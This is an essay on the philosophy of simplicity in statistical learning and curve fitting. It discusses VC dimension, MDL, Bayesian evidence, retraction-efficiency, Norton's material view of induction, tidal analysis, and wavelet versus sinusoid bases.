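Learning theorists measure the capacity of a family of hypotheses without referring to its parameters. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points with + and −, some member of the family produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinity if there is no largest set.

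The rules "+ to the right of c, − elsewhere" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but for two points they can't label the left one + and the right one −. The sine family has infinite VC dimension because it shatters some set of every size. It doesn't shatter every set, since no value of a gives the labels +, +, −, + at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, reports that Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented VC dimension, thought Occam's razor misleading because he took it to recommend few parameters. Sterkenburg replies that the sine family can reasonably count as maximally complex because it fits so many possible data. He does not claim that VC dimension is the only reasonable measure of simplicity. Its advantage is that it depends on which labellings a family contains, not on how anyone describes the members.

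### A guarantee that does not assume a simple truth

Sterkenburg uses VC dimension in an argument for Occam's razor. A learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from some unknown distribution and picks from a family the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on them. A hypothesis's training error is the share of these examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the expected share it gets wrong on new examples from the same distribution. The goal is a low true error, but the learner can measure only the training error.

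For one hypothesis chosen in advance, the two errors converge by the law of large numbers. A standard bound shows that 738 examples are enough to be 95% sure that the errors differ by at most five percentage points. But a learner who chooses after seeing the examples may pick a hypothesis that happened to do well on them. Guarding against this requires the two errors to be close for every hypothesis in the family at once. For the same accuracy and confidence, 2,120 examples are enough for a family of a thousand hypotheses, and 3,501 are enough for a family of a million.

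For infinite families, VC dimension takes the place of the number of hypotheses. If d is the VC dimension, ε the permitted gap between the errors and δ the permitted chance of failure, the number of examples needed is proportional, up to constant factors, to

(d − log δ) / ε²

Suppose that training error and true error are within ε of each other for every hypothesis in the family. The chosen hypothesis then has a true error at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the family's best member, which is at most ε above that member's true error. So the chosen hypothesis has a true error within 2ε of the lowest in the family. If the VC dimension is infinite, no learning method can guarantee anything comparable for every distribution.

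Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants a guarantee of this kind has a reason to express what they already know as a simple family of hypotheses, because a simpler family gives a stronger guarantee for a given number of examples. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple or that simple hypotheses are more probable.

It doesn't favour short descriptions either. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that any set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results. Webb also made this point. Sterkenburg accepts it and takes it to show that proofs of the razor are about small families of hypotheses, not simple members of those families.

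### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee compares the learner only with the best member of the chosen family, which may be bad. Suppose a lamp is on for the first half of the day and off for the second, and the family consists of all multiples of a sine with two cycles a day. Its VC dimension is 1, so a learner will quickly find a nearly optimal member. But every member except zero is positive for half the time the lamp is on and half the time it is off, so the best member is wrong half the time. Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, put the general point in 1999: the theorems show that a small family which happens to fit can be trusted, but give no help in finding one. (The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a family that suits every problem.)

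The smallest family has one member and a VC dimension of 0, so it has the best possible guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore recommends the simplest family that still expresses the learner's prior knowledge. A learner who knows too little to justify a small family can use Vapnik's structural risk minimisation. The learner lists several families, gives each a weight, and picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with its family's VC dimension. The choice of family then depends partly on the data, but the learner still has to choose the list and the weights.

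Sterkenburg names other limits of the guarantee. It applies to the procedure before the data arrive and doesn't give the probability that the hypothesis finally chosen is good. It assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. It must also hold for the worst distribution, so in practice far fewer examples than it requires may be enough. He acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks predict well.

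Sterkenburg concedes in a footnote that capacity can also depend on language if the things to be classified are redescribed. For example, the sine family has infinite VC dimension if the time x can be any real number. If time is instead described by the sample numbers 1 to 1,024, varying a in the same formula produces at most about 1.3 million different labellings. Shattering 21 points requires more than two million labellings, so the VC dimension is then at most 20.

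### Geometric complexity

Families with the same number of parameters can differ in what they can fit. Fechner's formula y = a ln(x + b) and Stevens's formula y = ax^b both describe how strong a stimulus of intensity x feels, and both have two parameters. Hanson and Fu, in *Applications of MDL to Selected Families of Models*, summarise a test by Pitt, Myung and Zhang in which Stevens's formula fitted the data better whichever formula had generated them. Neither the raw parameter count nor the family's dimension can correct for this.

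Hanson and Fu use a score from the minimum description length approach (MDL), which adds the misfit, −log L, to a geometric term:

G = (K/2) ln(N/2π) + ln ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ

K is the number of parameters θ, and I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters change. The integral roughly counts the distributions in the family that data could tell apart. The family with the lowest total score is preferred. With b between 0 and 3, this score favoured whichever formula had generated the data.

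The geometric term does not depend on how the parameters are written. Suppose the only parameter is a constant level between 0 and 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Then √I is 1, and its integral over that range is 6. If the level is instead measured in units ten times as large, it runs from 0 to 0.6, but a change of one unit moves the prediction ten times as far, so √I is 10 and the integral is still 6. The effects on √I and the range cancel in the same way for any smooth, one-to-one change of parameters.

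In practice the invariance is less complete. The integral for Stevens's formula is infinite unless someone sets an upper limit on b, and Hanson and Fu admit that restricting the range technically invalidates the invariance. The score is also reliable only for large samples.

### Bayesian evidence

Bayesians compare families by their evidence, which is the average probability that a family's members assign to the data, weighted by the members' prior probabilities. A flexible family spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to each. In Kelly's example, a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in k ways, of which only one agrees with the data. If the two theories start out equally probable and the complex theory's probability is divided equally among its k ways, the simple theory ends up k times as probable as the complex one.

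Changing the parameters leaves the evidence unchanged if the prior is transformed to match. The evidence can change if someone instead picks a flat prior to express ignorance, because a prior that is flat in one parameter is not flat in another. Suppose a wave's amplitude lies between 0 and 2. A flat prior on the amplitude gives a probability of 1/2 to amplitudes below 1, while a flat prior on its square, which is proportional to the energy, gives them 1/4. If the data place the amplitude very close to 0.5, the evidence for the family is half as large with the second prior. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to √(det I), which gives the same evidence in all coordinates. For large samples, minus the logarithm of that evidence is approximately Hanson and Fu's score.

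Jeffreys's rule does not determine how to divide probability between families. Kelly points out that treating theories equally means treating the particular ways they can be true unequally. If the complex theory can be true in k = 10 ways and each theory gets probability 1/2, each of those ways gets only 1/20. If all eleven possibilities get 1/11 instead, the simple theory has no advantage over the one version of its rival that still fits the data. Kelly therefore considers the Bayesian argument circular, since its conclusion depends on the initial division. This is a little harsh, because scientists sometimes have good reasons for a division, though ignorance alone is not one.

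### A family of wavelets against a family of sinusoids

A family built from k fixed wavelets is no simpler than one built from k fixed sinusoids by any of these measures. For example, the weighted sums of k fixed members of the Haar basis form a family of dimension k, as do the weighted sums of k fixed members of the sinusoid basis, so Akaike's penalty is the same for both.

Their VC dimension is also k if each function labels a point + where it is positive and − elsewhere. Because the k members are independent, there are k sample points at which suitable weights produce any values, so the family shatters those points. No k + 1 points can be shattered. The values a function takes at k + 1 points form a list of k + 1 numbers, but the family's lists span at most k dimensions. Some non-zero list w is therefore perpendicular to all of them, and we can choose its sign so that at least one entry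 is positive. If a function were labelled + exactly where w is positive, the sum of the products of its values with the entries of w would be positive, but that sum has to be zero. The proof uses only the number of members and their independence, so the result holds whatever form the members take.

The geometric term, G, is also the same for orthonormal families with equally many coefficients and equal coefficient ranges, because Hanson and Fu show that the Fisher matrix of such a family is a multiple of the identity. One of their simulations uses a noisy step of 256 values that average 0 in the left half and 1 in the right, with a noise standard deviation of 1. They compared families of functions that are constant on 1, 2, 4 or more equal pieces, which are the spans of the first 1, 2, 4 or more Haar functions. Two pieces had the lowest score. By their formula, going from one piece to two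 adds about 3 to G, while the misfit falls by about 32. Replacing the widest wavelet with the sine of frequency 1 would leave G unchanged if the ranges were equal, but would increase the misfit by about 6, because the sine captures only 81% of the step's energy. The wavelet scores better here because it fits better, and by a similar argument it would score worse on data from a sine.

It matters that the k members are fixed in advance. If a learner may instead use a multiple of any one member of a 1,024-member basis, the two bases still tie under squared error, because noise has the same distribution in every orthonormal basis. But when the data are pure noise, the best-fitting member absorbs about 12σ² of noise energy on average, while a member fixed beforehand absorbs σ². Counting only the one non-zero coefficient therefore understates the learner's freedom by a factor of about 12.

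VC dimension does differ between the bases in this case. A multiple of a Haar function is positive on one stretch of the domain, on all of it or nowhere, and any two such stretches are either nested or separate. Shattering three points would take stretches that overlap without being nested, so the VC dimension is 2. Multiples of a single sinusoid shatter at least nine points, by the same use of binary digits as before. Multiples of a single-point spike have VC dimension 1, which would make spikes simpler still, yet the step needs all 1,024 of them, so a lower VC dimension is not enough reason to prefer wavelets.

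Bonk avoids such ties by no longer requiring that a hypothesis stay equally simple when it is redescribed. He gives each member of a chosen basis an index between 0 and 1, with 1 for maximal simplicity, and requires that the index of a sum be no greater than the product of its members' indices. In a basis of polynomials, sin x gets an index of 0 because it needs infinitely many terms, but it can get a high index in Fourier's basis. Bonk compares a sin(bx) with a(1 − exp(−x²)) sin(bx), which have two parameters each. The first curve is simpler in Fourier's basis for suitable values of b, while both may get an index of 0 in a polynomial basis. Bonk's approach agrees better with intuition than the parameter count does, but it makes simplicity relative to a basis again.

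### Simplicity as an order of refutation

In *The Topology of Empirical Simplicity*, Kelly and Genin start from the idea that hypothesis A is at least as simple as hypothesis B if any information that refutes B would also refute A. Their definition of simplicity doesn't rely on counting parameters or labellings. Suppose scientists want to find the degree of a polynomial from finitely many inexact measurements. Such measurements can never exclude a very slight curvature, so data that refute every parabola also refute every straight line. The reverse doesn't hold, since data can rule out every straight line without ruling out every parabola.

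Under this definition, adding a principle to a theory would always make it simpler, because whatever refutes the original theory also refutes the extended one. Kelly and Genin therefore revise the definition so that A is simpler than B if A could be true in a situation where B is false but no information would ever refute B. The extended theory no longer counts as simpler than the original, because the original is true whenever the extended theory is.

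Kelly's earlier paper explains why anyone should prefer the simpler answer. A machine emits finitely many particles at irregular intervals, and a scientist has to say how many there will be in total. Suppose two have appeared. A scientist who says "two" has to retract if a third appears. A scientist who says "three" in advance must eventually switch to "two" if no more come, or else never reach the truth. If a third particle then appears, that scientist has to switch back to "three", and has made one retraction more than necessary. From then on, both can be forced to retract once for each new particle. Never guessing more particles than have appeared therefore minimizes the worst-case number of retractions, whatever the true number is.

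The same reasoning applies to hidden parameters, which become detectable one by one as samples grow. Kelly describes a problem with two unknown averages, whose true values are 0.05 and 0.005. BIC, a standard Bayesian criterion, first settles on both being zero, at around 200 observations. It changes to one non-zero average at around 30,000 and to two when there are millions. These changes are unavoidable, and they go steadily from simple to complex. The argument doesn't guarantee how soon the truth will be found, and it matters only to someone who cares about retractions. Kelly defends that concern by pointing to how severely scientists treat retracted articles.

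Kelly calls this account "grue-proof" because translating all the data and answers into grue and bleen doesn't change which data refute which answers. But he acknowledges that simplicity also depends on the question. If the question is whether all emeralds are green, "yes" is the simplest answer until someone finds an emerald that isn't. The same holds if the question is whether all emeralds are grue. If green and grue are separate answers to one question, neither is simpler than the other, because a green emerald first observed after 2050 refutes only grue and a blue one refutes only green. Kelly's rule then requires the scientist to suspend judgement until 2050.

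The simplicity of the step and the wave depends on the question in the same way. If the question is how many Haar coefficients are non-zero, the step at N = 1,024 belongs to the second-simplest answer and the wave to one of the most complex. If the question is about sinusoids, the order is roughly reversed. Changing the vocabulary doesn't change either question, but someone still has to choose between them. Kelly regards this dependence as an advantage, since efficiency is always relative to a problem, and it also explains why statisticians give special treatment to whichever precise hypothesis they have decided to test. This is convincing when the subject matter determines the question, as with the number of particles, but much less convincing here, because choosing between the questions amounts to choosing a basis.

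Kelly and Genin consider the question of whether a law is a polynomial or a sum of sinusoids, and of what degree. The answers of each kind form a sequence of increasing complexity. When the data refute the current answer, a scientist could move to whichever kind now needs fewer free parameters, a policy they associate with Popper, or to the kind that went longest without adjustment, a policy they associate with the philosopher Imre Lakatos. They show that no method for this problem is optimal in the sense of making only the changes of mind that every successful method can be forced to make. Under their theory, the scientist should try the answers of each kind in order, starting with the simplest, but the theory doesn't determine when to switch kinds.

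## The view that the right language reflects knowledge of the world

Someone with a record from a tide gauge would try sinusoids before polynomials, because tides follow the repeating motions of the moon and the sun. This fact about tides settles when to switch from one kind of function to the other, which Kelly and Genin's theory leaves open. The philosophers Elliott Sober and John Norton hold that every good appeal to simplicity rests on facts of this sort. If they are right, the relativist's fourth premise is false, because before seeing the data, people often know something that makes one language better than another.

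### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

Sober wrote in 1988 that an appeal to simplicity "is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory". Norton (2021), in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, defends the same view and illustrates it with footprints on a beach. A single track of alternating left and right prints could come from one bird, or from two one-legged birds hopping one behind the other. Everyone chooses the one bird, which is also the simpler hypothesis. Elsewhere, many tracks criss-cross the sand. One very busy bird would now be the simpler hypothesis, but everyone supposes that there was a flock. In both cases people rely on their knowledge that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common, and choosing the hypothesis with the fewest birds gives the right answer only when it agrees with that knowledge.

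Norton makes a similar argument about short descriptions. When general relativity became famous in 1919, the astronomer George Ellery Hale admitted that it was too complicated for him. By 1973 the standard textbook, which used a geometric language without coordinates, described general relativity as the theory with the simplest geometric foundation and Newton's theory as the complicated one. Norton concludes that people can't apply the advice to prefer simple laws until they specify a language, and that a language is suitable if the truths about its subject are short in it.

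Scientists can often tell that a language suits a subject before they know the particular truth they are looking for. For example, astronomers knew the moon's period long before anyone fitted a curve to the tides at a given port. Without such prior knowledge, the view would seem to explain nothing, because a basis tailored to a function also makes the truth short if that function is the true one.

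Norton does allow simplicity a role in deciding which hypothesis to try first. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. A straight line was easier to work with than a polynomial of degree ten, and if it had been wrong, new data would have shown that sooner. Trying the straight line first makes sense even in a world where straight-line laws are rare, but that is no reason to believe it is correct.

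### A straight line that no polynomial recovers

Norton simulated measurements of the relation y = x for x between 0 and 0.9, with very little noise. A straight-line fit recovers the relation almost perfectly. He then replaced x by z = arcsin x, the angle in radians whose sine is x. The true relation becomes y = sin z, and

sin z = z − z³/6 + z⁵/120 − …

with no last term. The usual procedure in curve fitting is to try a constant, then a straight line, then a parabola and so on, until the fit is good enough. It has to stop at some finite degree, so it can't return the true curve. Norton's fits of degrees one to four all pass close to the data, but they go wrong as soon as they leave the range of the measurements.

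The straight line fails because it can't bend enough to follow the curve. Even without noise, the best line in z is typically off by about 0.02 within the range of the data, but at x = 1 it predicts y = 1.35 instead of 1. A quartic fitted to noiseless data would miss by less than 1% at x = 1, so polynomials in z can describe the curve a little way beyond the data. The quartic fails because small measurement errors grow into large prediction errors when a flexible curve is extended beyond its data. The wrong variable therefore makes predictions worse by requiring more coefficients than the data can determine reliably. One simulation can't establish how much an unsuited basis reduces accuracy with real signals, which has to be measured.

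The example also works in reverse. If the true relation is y = z, the scientist who uses x needs an infinite series to express it. Norton concludes that the choice between x and z depends on the process that produced the data, whereas a relativist would conclude that it is arbitrary. Norton gives the example of a signal that weakens with distance r. If a medium absorbs the signal, its intensity is proportional to e^(−λr) for some constant λ, and the logarithm of the intensity plotted against r is a straight line. If the signal spreads out in space, its intensity is proportional to 1/r², and the logarithm of the intensity is a straight line only when plotted against the logarithm of r. An engineer who knows why the signal weakens therefore knows which scales to use.

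Background facts can also fix the order in which to try curves. When nineteenth-century astronomers sighted a new comet, they fitted a parabola, then an ellipse if the parabola failed, and then a hyperbola. Gravitation theory supplied these three curves. No general ranking of curves by simplicity would start with the parabola rather than a straight line. The astronomers started with it because comets visible from the earth usually have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell from a parabola near the sun.

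### Tides

In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed to predict tides by fitting a sum of sinusoids, called constituents, to the recorded water level at each port. He took their frequencies from astronomy. The moon's gravity raises two bulges of water on opposite sides of the earth, and a port passes both every 24 hours and 50 minutes, the time the earth takes to rotate once relative to the moon. The main lunar constituent therefore has a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes. The main solar constituent has a period of exactly 12 hours. The two fall in and out of step every 14.8 days, so the tides alternate between large spring tides and small neap tides.

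Norton reports finding no serious attempt, in a century and a half of work on tides, to use ordinary Fourier analysis instead. Ordinary analysis of a year's record would use waves that complete a whole number of cycles in the year. The main lunar tide completes about 705.28 cycles in 365 days, so it falls between two of these waves. The nearest frequency captures only about 77% of its energy, and capturing 99% takes about two dozen neighbouring frequencies, compared with one of Thomson's. Both sets consist entirely of sinusoids, so someone who has decided to use sinusoids still needs to know something about the source to choose the right ones.

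The United States National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration uses a standard set of 37 constituents for coastal tide predictions. At Annapolis, in Maryland, 24 of them have an amplitude above zero, and the largest is the main lunar one, at 0.457 feet. Predictions for difficult estuaries, such as those at Anchorage and Philadelphia, need more than a hundred. The 37 frequencies follow from a handful of astronomical rates, though without the astronomy such an unevenly spaced list looks far more complicated than 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same list serves every port on the coast, and nobody built it around the record at Annapolis, so the complaint about tailored bases is at least partly met here. The tidal language does still take some explaining.

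### What a linear system does to a wave

The frequencies of the sky reappear at Annapolis because of a general property of sinusoids. A system is linear if its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each one, and if multiplying an input by a constant multiplies the response by the same constant. Its laws do not change with time if delaying the input only delays the response. Suppose that a system with both properties receives the complex sinusoid e^(iωt), where ω is the frequency, and call its response R(t). If we delay the input by s, the response becomes R(t − s). But delaying a complex sinusoid by s is the same as multiplying it by the constant e^(−iωs), so by linearity the response is also e^(−iωs) R(t). Hence

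R(t − s) = e^(−iωs) R(t)

Setting t = 0, and then writing t for −s, gives R(t) = R(0) e^(iωt), so the response is the input times a constant. For a real sine wave, this means the amplitude and timing may change but the frequency can't.

A system that preserves the form of a sine can change the form of a step. For example, suppose a system replaces each value in a list with the average of that value and the one before it, counting the last value as the one before the first. The eight-point sine comes out as a sine of the same frequency, with 92% of the amplitude and a delay of half a place. The eight-point step comes out as (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1), which takes five Haar wavelets to represent instead of one.

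The deep ocean responds to the pull of the moon and the sun in a roughly linear way. A coast therefore changes the height and timing of each tidal constituent but not its frequency, so analysts need the local record only for height and timing. In shallow water the response is no longer linear, and new frequencies appear. The main lunar tide, which peaks twice a day, produces smaller tides with four and six peaks a day. The frequency of another shallow-water constituent is the sum of the frequencies of two others. Analysts include these frequencies in their list because they know where the response stops being linear.

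A linear system can produce a signal that is not sparse in sinusoids, because its input may not be a sum of a few waves. If someone connects a battery to a resistor and a capacitor, the circuit is linear and its laws do not change over time, but the voltage on the capacitor rises along an exponential curve, which is not sparse in sinusoids or in Haar wavelets. Tides need few sinusoids both because the ocean is nearly linear and because the causes of tides are periodic.

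### Edges and sudden events

Many causes act at one place or one moment, as when someone flips a switch or one object in a photograph partly hides another. Like the step, the resulting jump in the signal affects only a few wavelet coefficients but a great many sinusoid coefficients. If the photographer moves one object, the wavelet coefficients for distant parts of the picture stay the same, while the sinusoid coefficients change throughout. Wavelets suit such signals because each cause has its own few coefficients.

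Describing sea level takes both periodic and local functions. Strong winds can raise or lower the water considerably, but port authorities need tide tables years in advance, and forecasters can't predict the weather that far ahead. The standard constituents include waves with periods of a year, half a year and a day, which partly account for regular weather. A storm has no period, and its effect on the record looks more like a bump than a wave. An analyst describing a past record, storms included, would do best with the astronomical sinusoids plus some local functions, much as the sum of the step and the sine took two numbers in a combined set and hundreds in either basis alone.

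### Natural kinds and natural properties

Sober and Norton appeal only to local facts about birds, comets or tides. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the world itself is divided into kinds and that a good language names them. W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that green things are similar to one another in a way that grue things are not, and that induction works for words that pick out kinds. He explained our ability to recognise kinds by natural selection, since animals whose sense of similarity led them to false expectations tended to die before reproducing. He also thought science corrects this inborn sense, as when biologists stopped grouping whales with fish. He expected a mature science to replace the general notion of similarity with a specific account, such as one of shared chemical composition. This is close to Norton's view of simplicity, because the general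 notion again stands in for more specific facts.

David Lewis went further in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. He needed this distinction for his theory of laws, which identifies the laws of nature with the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity and strength. Lewis saw that the theory fails if any word may count as basic. For any true system, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single law "everything is F" is then as strong as the whole system and could hardly be shorter. Rewriting a theory as Ξ = 0 uses the same trick. Lewis blocked it by requiring basic terms to refer to perfectly natural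 properties.

This would rule out grue and a basis tailored to an arbitrary list, because both have long definitions in physical terms. It does much less to decide between the step and the wave, because both are patterns in the same physical quantity, such as brightness or voltage, and both have short definitions. No fundamental property makes either one the more natural shape for signals in general. The process at work in a particular lamp or harbour favours one of them, and the local version of the view is enough to explain that. Lewis's stronger version relies on physics to discover the natural properties, but Bas van Fraassen objected that a science could pass every test we set it and still use the wrong words.

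### The learner's own building blocks

Psychologists can ask which language people and animals use when they find one pattern easier than another. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that formal simplicity is generally a poor guide to what is easy to learn, which depends on the operations a learner already has. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it consists of two copies of a shape side by side, although symmetry requires the extra step of reversing the second copy. Animals readily learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but have great difficulty connecting a taste with pain, even though these associations are equally complex in formal terms.

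Repetition gives the clearest comparison, because the same rule can be tested on different material. Seven-month-old infants who have heard syllable sequences such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" recognise the pattern in new syllables. Adults fail to learn a repetition pattern when the repeated elements are parts of speech, as in noun, noun, verb, even though they can identify nouns and verbs and learn other rules about their order.

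These findings are good evidence against using one formal measure to predict what people will find easy, but weaker evidence against simplicity itself, because the formal measure already assumes a language. Symmetry takes more steps than copying only if reversal is not a basic operation, and it may well be one for the human visual system. Endress agrees that a workable measure of complexity should start from the learner's own operations.

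Ptolemy described the motion of the planets with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move on other circles. According to a historian whom Endress quotes, this method amounts to a Fourier series and was the most efficient one for astronomers who calculated with ruler and compass. The astronomers chose a basis that suited their tools, and it predicted planetary positions well even though the earth is not at the centre. So a learner's building blocks need not match the causes of what the learner observes. Inborn building blocks may match them to some degree because evolution shaped them in a particular environment, as with the tendency to associate taste with sickness, but they may not match the causes of signals our ancestors never had to deal with.

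### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning seem to show that knowledge of the world is indispensable. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first versions in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, a learner guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. There are eight possible histories. A guess can be based on any of seven possible records (one empty record before the first day, two after one day and four after two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for guessing.

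| Wrong guesses out of three | Number of histories, for any rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

All 128 rules have the same row of results, because for any rule, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. If the eight histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average, so a rule that predicts tomorrow will resemble today does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

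The result depends on weighting all the histories equally, which is the same as assuming that a fair coin decides every breakfast. After two tasty bowls the third is still as likely to be bad as good, so nobody could learn anything from the record. For functions, almost all the lists that the theorem averages over are noise. Noise has no short description in wavelets, sinusoids or any other basis chosen beforehand, so no basis does better than another.

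Wolpert replied that anyone who rejects equal weights must justify some other weights, and that as many of the alternatives favour one algorithm as favour another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting the alternatives this way assumes equal weights again, this time over the alternatives themselves. They hold that it was up to Wolpert to justify his own weights, and that he never did. This seems right, because giving equal weights amounts to assuming that the world works like a coin, which is different from not knowing how it works.

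A weaker theorem holds without any weights. Every rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. So every such rule has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but point out that many standard methods also take a second input, a family of hypotheses or a prior probability, through which the user supplies assumptions about the problem. A least-squares program, for instance, will fit tidal constituents to a harbour record or wavelets to a photograph, depending on which family of functions its user gives it.

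The method itself can then have a general justification relative to what the user supplies, such as the guarantee for families of low VC dimension. A basis fits into this scheme as part of what the user supplies. The scheme does not justify the choice of basis, so in the harbour example someone still has to know that there are tides.

### Whether the view is circular

Knowing that the harbour has tides already requires induction. Thomson took his frequencies from gravitation theory, which astronomers had inferred from observed orbits using curves and variables they chose. If every induction needs a language suited to the facts, and people can identify that language only by induction, the view appears to assume what it was meant to explain.

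Sober thought that his position answered David Hume's argument against induction but not the scepticism behind it. He accused Hume of moving from "every induction needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every induction needs", which doesn't follow. The scepticism remained, he thought, because each local assumption needs support, which rests on further assumptions, and he saw no stage at which present observations are enough by themselves. Thomas Kelly (not the Kelly of the argument about retractions) similarly objected to Norton that people who know only particular observations couldn't take a first step beyond them, because they would need a general fact to do so.

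Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, replies that science is like an arch, in which each stone depends on stones above it as well as below, whereas both objections picture it as a tower in which each layer rests only on those below. Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of distance, implies that planets move in ellipses. Newton in turn supported that law by pointing out that the planets' orbits very nearly close on themselves. Scientists begin with provisional hypotheses, which serve as scaffolding does for an unfinished arch, and must later either find support for them or give them up.

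Mutual support of this kind is worthless if it can't fail. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* uses as its standard example of a worthless circle a fortune-teller who consults a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable. The astronomers' reasoning is also circular, but observations can contradict it. If gravity weakened as 1/r^(2 + δ), with δ very small, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit would turn by about 180 × δ degrees in each revolution. Mercury's orbit does turn slightly more than the pull of the other planets can explain. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed δ = 0.00000016 to account for it. Over Mercury's 415 or so revolutions in a century, that comes to 43 seconds of arc, about a hundredth of a degree. Hall's law was later abandoned, but the discrepancy remained and eventually counted in favour of Einstein's theory, so curves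 that physicists had chosen using Newton's law helped to overturn that law.

The appeal to knowledge of the world is a good reply to anyone who says that the choice of basis is arbitrary given the rest of what we know. Someone describing a lamp or a harbour already knows something about the world, and can check the facts behind the choice in other ways, for example by looking at the switch or timing the moon. It is a weaker reply to someone who doubts everything at once. Norton admits that people might build different structures on the same observations, but answers that rival systems eventually cover the same subject matter, and that one of them then typically prevails. But suppose that someone translates all of science into grue-like terms, so that its predictions match ours until 2050 and differ afterwards. The parts of that science would support each other as well as the parts of ours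 do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also do not think that the appeal to local assumptions ends the regress, though they find it closer to how researchers justify their methods in practice.

Facts about the source may also leave a choice open because it depends on the proper standards and aims of inference. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton's theory, objects that the main disputes about induction concern these standards and aims, not facts about the subject. The choice between wavelets and sinusoids depends partly on such a standard. If 20% of the energy is allowed as error, one wavelet describes the sine adequately, but no fact about the sine's source determines whether 20% is acceptable.

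The view helps least when there is little background knowledge. Thomson knew the orbits of the earth and the moon very accurately, but a scientist with an unfamiliar signal may know nothing comparable. Under Norton's scaffolding, that scientist can adopt sinusoids or wavelets as a provisional hypothesis, but the signal itself may be the only evidence available for deciding whether to keep them.

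## The view that the data should choose the representation

Someone with an unfamiliar signal can try many bases and keep whichever gives the shortest description. Engineers call this *basis selection*, and *Basis Selection in Function Decomposition* states its aim as automatically finding a basis in which one's signals are sparse. If this works, the relativist's fifth premise, that the data do not make one language the right one, is false. But if every orthonormal basis is allowed, the shortest description always comes from a basis tailored to the signal, including its noise. The method therefore needs a limited list of bases, called a library, and a penalty for choosing from it.

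### The best-basis search

*Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection* (Coifman and Wickerhauser, 1992) gives a fast way to search a very large library of bases. Its wavelet packets come from repeating one operation. In the Haar version, this operation replaces a list with two lists of half the length, one of the sums of neighbouring pairs and the other of their differences, all divided by √2. The operation is a rotation, so it loses no information. Each new list can then be split again or left alone. Eight values give a tree with the original list at the top, then two lists of four, four lists of two, and eight single numbers.

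Every choice of where to stop splitting gives an orthonormal basis. Never splitting gives single-point spikes. Splitting only the sums each time gives the Haar basis. Splitting everything gives the Walsh basis, whose members switch between a positive value and its negative.

To compare bases, Coifman and Wickerhauser mainly used entropy, which is high when the coefficients are all about the same size and low when a few of them carry nearly all the energy. A coefficient with a share p of the signal's energy adds −p log₂ p bits to the total. The search starts at the bottom of the tree and compares each list with the best result of splitting it. The comparisons for the eight-point sine are below, with S for sums and D for differences (so SD means the differences of the sums).

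| List | Entries | Cost if left alone | Lowest cost if split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 1.21, −1.21 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| SD | −0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| DS | −0.21, 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| DD | −0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| S | 0.50, 1.21, −0.50, −1.21 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| D | −0.50, 0.21, 0.50, −0.21 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Whole signal | the eight values | 2.50 | 1.20 |

Every split lowers the entropy, so the search ends at the Walsh basis. The sine has four non-zero coefficients in that basis and seven in the Haar basis, and its entropy is 1.20 bits rather than 1.47. For the step, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, 1 and then 0 as the sums are split, leaving one non-zero coefficient.

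The search finds the best basis in the library because the cost is a sum over coefficients. The best way to treat the sums therefore doesn't depend on how the differences are treated, so one comparison per list is enough. For N = 1,024, the search needs 1,023 comparisons.

Coifman and Wickerhauser's other library uses sine waves confined to intervals of time. The search merges two neighbouring intervals if that lowers the entropy. They used this search to cut a recording of part of the word "armadillo" into intervals that suited its changing frequencies.

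### The cost of naming a basis

Let A(L) be the number of bases in a tree with L levels of splitting. We can leave the top list alone, which gives one basis, or split it and choose a basis for each half independently. Hence

A(L + 1) = 1 + A(L)², with A(0) = 1

This gives 2, 5 and then 26 bases for N = 8. OEIS's *Number of binary trees of height n*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives a growth rate for such trees that works out at about 1.503ᴺ. At N = 1,024 the library therefore has about 2⁶⁰² bases. (Coifman and Wickerhauser's round figure of 2ᴺ is too high.)

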